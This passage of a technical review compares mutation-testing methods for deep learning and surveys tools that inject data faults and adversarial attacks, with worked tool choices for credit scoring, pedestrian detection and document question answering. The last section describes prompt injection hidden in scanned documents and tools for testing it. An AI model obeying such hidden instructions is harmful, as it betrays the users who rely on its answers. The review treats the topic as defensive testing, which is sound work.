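The choice of repaired data may also have contributed. CleanML has no definitive correct version of its datasets, so Ahmed and colleagues tried several automatic cleaning methods and kept the version on which the model performed best. That version probably still contained errors. If cleaning made little difference to the model, much of the measured "fault" would be ordinary variation between training runs, which mutants couldn't be expected to match.

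A mutant can score well on coupling without resembling the fault, which is a good reason to look at similarity as well. One of the three operators with the highest median coupling, at about 0.6, removes the validation set, yet in the experiments of Humbatova and colleagues it never produced a killable mutant. Few inputs kill a mutant that hardly differs from the original, and those are probably borderline cases whose outcome almost any change to the model can alter.

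### Ties, repetitions and the supply of real faults

When two sets of mutants had the same median, Ahmed and colleagues ranked the pre-training mutants higher because, they argued, these more often included a few exceptionally realistic mutants. But DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, compared with 30 and 16 for the two uses of DeepMutation++, and a larger set will contain more exceptional cases by chance alone.

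The tie-break does not seem to explain the result. Both measures were close to zero for seven faults. Even if all seven were ties that went to DeepCrime, leaving them out would lower its share of wins only from 65% to 62% for coupling and from 74% to 72% for similarity. Ahmed and colleagues also compared the medians with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not depend on the tie-break, and found significant differences on both measures.

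A bigger limitation is that they trained each model only five times, so every estimated killing probability is a multiple of 0.2. An input with a true probability of 0.1 would have no kills in 59% of such experiments. These random errors also lower the similarity score. If a mutant behaved exactly like the real fault and every input had a killing probability of 0.5 for both, the expected similarity would be only about 0.6 instead of 1 with five independent runs of each. With 20 runs of each, it would be about 0.78.

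This affects both kinds of mutant, so it is unlikely to have reversed their ranking, but the published similarities understate how well the best mutants match. Ahmed and colleagues used only five runs because making the pre-training mutants for some faults already took days. Measuring the similarity between two sets of runs of the same faulty model would improve the comparison with little extra computation, because it gives the highest score a mutant could realistically reach.

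Some of the real faults were poor test cases. In one, the training set had only 20 records and every pre-training mutant reached 100% accuracy. In another, one class was so dominant that the original, faulty and mutant models all performed identically. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking for such problems before making any mutants. They could sometimes still detect differences by measuring the loss, which can change even when every answer stays correct.

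Better examples are hard to find. Only 86 of the 221 faults in the four collections met the requirements. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow were reproducible. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) could reproduce only about half of the faults they examined from published collections.

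The surviving sample also contains only classifiers written with the Keras library and leaves out faults that crash the program. People are more likely to notice and report faults with large effects, so faults with small effects may be missing too. An organisation could build a better sample of data faults by keeping a copy of each of its datasets before and after a correction.

### Cheaper mutants

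Mutation testing takes much longer with more realistic mutants. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) cite a comparison on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. Testing took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which creates mutants after training, and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which creates them before training. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by improving post-training mutants, making fewer pre-training mutants, and predicting what a pre-training mutant would look like.

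MUFF takes the first approach. Kim and colleagues suspected that DeepMutation++'s changes were too drastic, since inverting a neuron can damage a model so badly that any test set would reveal it. MUFF's operators instead weaken connections by multiplying selected weights by 1 − *λ*, where *λ* lies between 0 and 1. For example, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.56 when *λ* is 0.3. One operator picks weights at random from the whole network, and the other picks neurons and weakens their outgoing connections. MUFF then uses a binary search to look for the smallest *λ* whose effect can be detected with the training set. It also makes up to 100 copies of each mutant, stopping once the mutant's average performance is stable, and discards the mutant if its average never stabilizes.

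MUFF took an average of 339 seconds per mutant, compared with 20,545 seconds (nearly six hours) for DeepCrime. Its sensitivity to a weakened test set averaged 77% over four systems, against 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. Part of this lead may come from the scoring, because Kim and colleagues counted sensitivity as 100% whenever the search found no usable mutant with the weak test set. MUFF's speed and sensitivity make it a promising way to grade test sets. However, its mutants differ markedly from DeepCrime's in neuron activity, and they still need to be compared with real faults before anyone uses them as substitutes.

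Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, with two colleagues, tried to make fewer pre-training mutants by dropping unproductive settings. They scored each mutant for realism, using the similarity measure above, and for resistance to killing:

resistance = (1 − *S*)(1 − *D*)

Here *S* is the mutant's average killing probability over the test set, and *D* measures how many of all the mutants are killed by the inputs that kill this one. Suppose *S* is 0.1. If those inputs kill 80% of all mutants, the resistance is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If they kill only 30%, the resistance is 0.63, because killing this mutant takes more specialised inputs.

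Resistance and realism were largely unrelated, so a mutant that is hard to kill is not necessarily realistic. Ahmed and Makedonski grouped the settings into 123 families and kept the 51 in which at least a quarter of the mutants scored above the median on both. They then applied this selection to the defect4ML faults, which they had not used to make it. The number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while the median resistance and realism hardly changed.

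The share of mutants that were good on both counts rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, but their number fell from about 1,090 to 580. The selection kept 44% of all mutants and 53% of the good ones, which is only moderately better than dropping mutants at random. If computing time fell in proportion to the number of mutants, the 123 hours in the LeNet-5 comparison would fall to about 55.

TensorMutation, from November 2026, creates mutants without retraining a model for each one. Its developers had earlier found that even chains of hand-written mutations could not reproduce most real faults in ordinary programs, and proposed learning mutations from examples instead. They trained a graph neural network, a model that processes points and the connections between them, on pairs of original models and their DeepCrime mutants. The whole collection contains 25,252 pairs from 71 small classifiers. Given a new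 trained model and a requested fault, such as a lower learning rate, the network predicts how the fault would have changed each weight. TensorMutation then adds these changes to the model's weights.

The predictions were only roughly right. On nine classifiers that were not in the network's training data, the median cosine similarity between the predicted and true changes was 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Ahmed and colleagues then compared the mutants with 12 real faults and included a control that changes the weights by the same overall amount as TensorMutation but in a random direction.

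| Mutants | Median similarity to real faults | Adjusted p-value for the difference from TensorMutation |
|---|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 | – |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 0.322 |
| Random control | 0.117 | 0.168 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 0.018 |

Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ was significant. TensorMutation did better than the random control on nine of the ten faults where they differed, so the learned direction may well help, but 12 faults are too few to establish that. Two of the 12 could not distinguish any of the methods; one had only seven test inputs, and the other had 200 but only two distinct ones.

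In the control, random changes to the weights came close to DeepCrime's median similarity to real faults, even though DeepCrime's operators imitate documented mistakes. Mutants and real faults probably overlap partly because a model easily gets some inputs wrong after any kind of damage. The 2025 study had no such control, so it cannot show how much of DeepCrime's realism comes from imitating the right fault.

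Severity explains another part of the mismatch. On four of the defect4ML faults, the real fault caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many kills as DeepCrime's mutants, which capped their similarity at values from 0.25 down to 0.008. DeepCrime is designed to find mild mutants because they are the most useful for exposing gaps in a test set. Someone who needs a substitute for a real fault should set the severity to match faults seen in practice.

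TensorMutation does not yet help with data faults, because all 11 of the operators it learned change the training program. To find out whether a test set can detect wrong labels or missing records, a tester still has to inject those faults into the data and retrain the model. The least compute-intensive way to do this is to choose a few faults that are likely to occur in the pipeline and do repeated runs of only those.

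## Which tools cover which faults

More than a dozen programs can inject wrong labels or missing values into datasets. Researchers have repeatedly reported that suitable tools do not exist, which is out of date if they mean that no software injects faults into datasets. At the end of 2026, they still appear to be right that no single tool covers both noise and attacks for several kinds of data and for whole pipelines.

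### Where the claim comes from

When Nurminen and colleagues introduced dpEmu in 2019, they described two existing tools that inject faults. DeepMutation injects them into training data and models, and they acknowledged that many of its operators resemble dpEmu's. AVFI injects sensor faults into the control systems of autonomous vehicles. They also knew of programs that find and repair errors in datasets, but their claim that "there does not seem to be tools that allow injection" of errors was too strong. dpEmu added breadth by accepting images, text, time series and sound.

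Narayanan and Pattabiraman (2021) say they built *TF-DM* because the developers of existing mutation tools for machine learning mostly wanted to improve test data, not to measure how well models withstand faulty data. The same laboratory's other injector, TensorFI, did not fill this gap because Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, in *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications*, restrict it to hardware and software faults and assume that the program's inputs are correct.

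Researchers continued to make similar claims after several data-fault injectors had appeared. In *PuckTrick*, Agostini, Maurino and Spahiu (2025) wrote that they knew of no study that had defined a systematic way to introduce realistic errors into a dataset. Zhu and colleagues, who were more specific, compared seven earlier projects and found that none searches for the worst case. Six of the seven corrupt data, and three can aim the errors at particular groups. The comparison leaves out dpEmu and TF-DM.

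Part of the problem is that people who study noise and people who study attacks use different words. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub systematically and found 28 tools, but not dpEmu, Jenga, tab_err or PuckTrick. They took their search terms from 11 known tools, most of them for adversarial attacks, so the search was unlikely to find a library described as injecting "data errors".

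### What a comprehensive tool would need

To settle the broader claim, we need to say what "comprehensive" means. Judging by the experiments described so far, such a tool would have to:

- damage both training data and the inputs to a finished model
- handle tables, images, text and time series
- inject random, structured and adversarial faults
- run the whole pipeline, including cleaning and preprocessing
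- record each fault so that someone else can repeat the run
- measure the effect against a golden model.

The table below compares the main candidates, including four attack libraries and AURORA. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the largest of these libraries that is still in active development. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a program for attacking models of tabular data. The last column gives the latest recorded release or commit (a saved change to the code) for tab_err and the attack libraries, and the year of publication for the rest.

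| Tool | What it damages | Pattern of faults | Data and frameworks | What the tester gets | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-DM | Training data | Random; targeted wrong labels | TensorFlow 2 programs | Model trained on faulty data | 2021 |
| dpEmu | Training and test data | Random; others need a custom filter | Images, text, time series, sound; any Python framework | Scores and plots | 2019 |
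| Jenga | Inputs to a trained model | Random, structured | Tables and text; Python | Scores | 2021 |
| tab_err | Any table | Random, structured | Tables; any framework | Damaged table and error mask | December 2025 |
| PuckTrick | Any table | Random, structured | Tables; Python | Damaged table | 2025 |
| CURED | Held-back fifth of a table | Random, structured | Small tables; web page | Cleaning results and model scores | 2026 |
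| SAVAGE | Training data | Structured, worst case | Tables; any pipeline | Most harmful pattern and its score | 2025 |
| DeepCrime | Training data and program | Mostly random | Keras | Mutation score | 2021 |
| TensorFI 1 and 2 | The model's calculations | Flipped bits, zeros, random values | TensorFlow 1 or 2 | Changed predictions | 2022 |
| ART | Inputs and training data | Adversarial | Several kinds of data; TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and others | Attacks, defences and metrics | 2025 |
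| Foolbox | Inputs | Adversarial | Mainly images; PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Attacked inputs | 2024 |
| CleverHans | Inputs | Adversarial | Mainly images; PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Attacked inputs | 2023 |
| TextAttack | Inputs | Adversarial | Text | Attacked inputs and success rates | 2025 |
| AURORA | Inputs | Adversarial | Tables | Report and robustness score | 2026 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | Inputs | Random, at five severities | Images; any framework | Damaged images | 2019 |

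No tool in the table meets all six requirements. DpEmu comes closest for accidental faults, but it does not cover attacks, and testers have to write their own code to concentrate errors in one group. ART covers attacks on both inputs and training data, but it does not simulate sensor drift or data-entry mistakes.

### What the data-fault injectors offer

DependableSystemsLab's *TensorFlow Data Mutator (TF-DM)* is easy to configure but limited. It lists five fault types: removal, repetition, shuffling, added noise and wrong labels. The user enters a fault type and an amount, given as a whole number, in a configuration file, which also serves as a simple record of the run. Narayanan counts adversarial inputs among the data faults that matter, but TF-DM's list doesn't include them. The closest feature is an option to give chosen records a particular wrong label. As of early 2025, the code repository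 had only three commits and no release.

For tables, calgo-lab's *tab_err* offers the most control over where errors fall. It returns a damaged table and leaves training and measurement to the tester, so it works with any model. It reached version 0.2.1 on 17 December 2025. A version number below 1.0 usually means the developers may still change how the software works, so a tester should record the exact version.

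PuckTrick is a library designed to make artificial data, which is often unrealistically clean, more like real data. It can damage numbers, categories, dates and times, for example by shifting a timestamp or changing its format. In tests, some models trained on the damaged artificial data did better than models trained on the clean version.

CURED is a web interface to tab_err that adds cleaning, a prediction task and the MechDetect algorithm. It is the only program in the table that covers injection, repair and diagnosis, but Chandler and colleagues built it as a demonstration. It accepts only tables with fewer than 10 columns and fewer than 10,000 rows. It trains the cleaner and the model on 80% of the rows and injects errors into only the other 20%, so it cannot test the effect of faulty training data.

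TensorFI injects faults into a model rather than its data, and is included here mainly because people may mistake it for a data-fault injector. The first version copies a TensorFlow 1 program's graph of operations and corrupts the results of chosen operations in the copy. TensorFlow 2 programs do not always have such a graph, so the second version changes the weights or outputs of a network's layers directly. Both versions act only while a trained model is making predictions, so they can test whether a flipped bit in memory makes the model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but not whether a wrong training label would.

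Later injectors from this tradition removed the dependence on TensorFlow but did not add support for data faults. *LLTFI* (Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2022) works with programs written in several frameworks, and *GoldenTransformer* (2025) injects faults into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Why noise and attacks still need separate software

One practical reason for the split is that an injector of accidental faults needs only the data, while an attack on a finished model also needs the model, to calculate gradients or try out inputs. DpEmu injects its faults before it runs any model, so there may be no trained model to attack. A user could write a filter that calls a previously trained model, but would have to write most of the attack software themselves.

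Attack libraries usually start from a model that accepts preprocessed numerical inputs, so they don't test the cleaning and preprocessing steps. As a result, an attack might make a change so small that the real pipeline would round it away, or produce a category that the entry form would reject.

SAVAGE partly combines the two. It searches for harmful errors, as an attacker would, but looks for ones that an office or a hospital might make by accident. The same approach could in principle cover inputs and other kinds of data, but so far it covers only errors in training tables.

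Two older text tools, TextFlint and Robustness Gym, offer both ordinary changes and attacks. TextFlint's changes include imitated typing and text-recognition mistakes. However, the last commits that Owotogbe and colleagues recorded were in 2022 for TextFlint and 2021 for Robustness Gym, before most of today's language-model pipelines existed. Among the newer tools, AURORA covers only attacks, and tab_err, PuckTrick and CURED cover only errors.

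### Failures that no tool injects

Even a complete set of data-fault tools would miss many of the ways AI systems fail. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 160 papers and code repositories and compares reported failures with the faults that tools can inject.

| Part of the system | Failure types with a tool | Failure types without one |
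|---|---|---|
| Service that users reach | 7 of 9 | Defective code; configuration faults, such as an outdated model or a wrong file path |
| Model and its training | 10 of 10 | None |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | 2 of 6 | Misused functions; configuration, performance and code faults |

These counts overstate coverage because they include any failure type that a tool can imitate even in part. Yu and colleagues credit DeepCrime with covering faulty preprocessing, although it cannot blank out individual values. They also list TensorFI as covering data faults in frameworks, a category that includes inputs of the wrong shape or type. TensorFI's developers stated that they assumed correct inputs, so the listing can only refer to its ability to corrupt numbers inside the program.

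The missing fault types matter for data because defective code and bad configuration often cause the model to receive wrong data. A tester can imitate the effects of these faults without a special tool. For example, the tester can run last year's model on this month's records to emulate an outdated model, or shift a column down by a row to emulate a bug that misaligns data. This shows how the pipeline handles the effects, but not whether its monitoring would find the bug.

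For drift, Yu and colleagues list MOA and scikit-multiflow, which simulate sudden and gradual changes in the data or in their relation to the outcome. They conclude that users may need several tools to cover the failures they care about.

### Checking whether a tool still works

Many of these programs are research code that nobody updates. Of the 28 robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, five had received a commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026: ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. Another 22 had not, and the owner of the remaining one, PromptBench, had archived it. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about three years and five months of their first commit.

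Popularity is a poor guide to whether a tool is still maintained. CleverHans has more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, the most of any tool in the study, but its last commit dates from 2023. An inactive tool may still be useful, since the mathematics of its attacks remains valid. The usual problem is that a new version of PyTorch or Python breaks the old code. A tester can run the tool in a container, an isolated software environment with the old versions installed, and export the damaged data for use elsewhere.

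Evasion attacks make up 89.1% of the attack support in the study's 28 tools, and poisoning, backdoors and model theft make up the rest. Only three of the tools are for large language models.

The same attack may also be more effective in one library than in another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduces AttackBench, a public ranking of gradient-based attack implementations. The ranking is worth consulting before choosing a library.

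Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact commit or release, the date, the framework version and the settings whenever a robustness test supports a safety or legal decision. For data faults, the tester should also record the random seed and list the damaged records. With that information, someone can repeat the test even after the tool's developers have stopped working on it.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

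Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. It includes data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It does not set a fault rate or pass mark, or list approved tools, so developers have to justify their choice of tests.

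These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The remaining high-risk rules, mainly for AI in products that already need safety approval, apply from August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mostly delayed the requirements for high-risk systems and left their content largely unchanged. Developers therefore have little reason to wait for easier requirements.

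NIST, the US standards agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and so has no application date. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, organisations following it should manage harmful bias and faults in data quality, and evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. An organisation that tests only random noise, or only attacks, would not address everything in either document.

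### Choosing tools for a credit-scoring table

Suppose a lender has a table of 30,000 past loan applications with 20 columns and uses it to train a model that predicts default. The table is too large for CURED, but tab_err can add errors to it under all three error mechanisms. With three mechanisms, four fault rates and 20 repetitions, the lender trains 240 models on faulty data, plus 20 golden models. If each model takes 30 seconds to train, the experiment takes a little over two hours.

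A SAVAGE-style search can then look for harmful patterns that nobody thought to write down. If the lender worries about a recession, MOA or scikit-multiflow can help simulate a gradual change in who defaults.

Applicants may also lie, so the lender needs an attack tool. General attack libraries can produce impossible applications, such as one from a person who both owns and rents the same home. AURORA includes versions of its attacks that round numbers where necessary and select exactly one category in each categorical column. Most of its attacks need only the model's outputs, so they suit models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

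AURORA also gives less weight to attacks that change an application too much. It measures the distance between the original and altered rows and compares it with a threshold:

threshold = 2*C* + Σ|median(*Xⱼ*)|

*C* is the number of categorical columns, and the sum covers the numeric columns *Xⱼ*. If a table has four categorical columns and the medians add up to 2, the threshold is 10. An altered application at a distance of 10 counts fully, one at 15 counts for 55%, and one at 20 for 10%.

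This threshold is loose for credit scoring. Changing a category adds 2 to the distance, so an attack can change all four categories, for a total of 8, and still count fully. The distance also does not reflect which columns an applicant controls. The lender should hold constant the columns that it checks independently, such as the date of birth, and set believable limits for the others. A low score for successful attacks may mean either that the model resisted or that the attacks found only implausible applications.

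### Choosing tools for a camera-based detector

For a system that finds pedestrians in camera images, dpEmu has filters for blur, rain, snow and low resolution, and the ImageNet-C code adds more kinds of noise and compression. The tester can have dpEmu write the damaged images to files and start the detector as a separate program, which helps if the two need different versions of the same software. To check whether the artificial faults are realistic, the tester can compare them with a few hundred photographs taken by the real camera in bad weather.

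ART is the natural choice for attacks because its developers still maintain it and it supports object detectors as well as classifiers, while Foolbox is mainly for classifiers. The tester also has to decide what an attacker could physically do. Changing every pixel slightly requires access to the video signal, but an attacker without that access can still put a sticker on a sign.

Faults in the training labels need custom code. Annotators can miss a pedestrian or draw a box in the wrong place, and none of TF-DM's five fault types moves a box. A short function can delete or shift a chosen share of the boxes. If the detector runs on a computer in a vehicle, memory errors are also a concern, and an injector such as TensorFI or LLTFI can simulate them.

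### Choosing tools for a document-answering system

A company that lets a language model answer questions from scanned contracts needs the widest mix of tools. DpEmu can add text-recognition errors to the documents and remove passages from them, and MulTypo can add typing errors to the questions. General network tools can simulate a failing search service. Yu and colleagues list Istio for returning errors and Toxiproxy for adding delays.

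Among attacks, the main danger is prompt injection, in which an instruction is hidden in a document. Yu and colleagues list HouYi, which tests for this without access to the model's parameters. LLMart is more recent and was still active in January 2026. PromptBench is better known than either, but the project is archived, so a company should hesitate to build a new test on it. Fixed lists of malicious instructions are only a start, and the company should add adaptive ones.

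The company could put the same 200 questions to four copies of the collection: one clean, one with text-recognition errors, one with every tenth page missing and one with hidden instructions. It would then grade the 800 answers as correct, wrong or an admission that the information is missing. For the copy with hidden instructions, it should also check whether the system obeyed them. No tool in the comparison keeps a common record across these tests, so the company has to log which passages it damaged and which ones the search returned for each question. Without that log, it can't tell whether the system failed to find the right clause or misread it.
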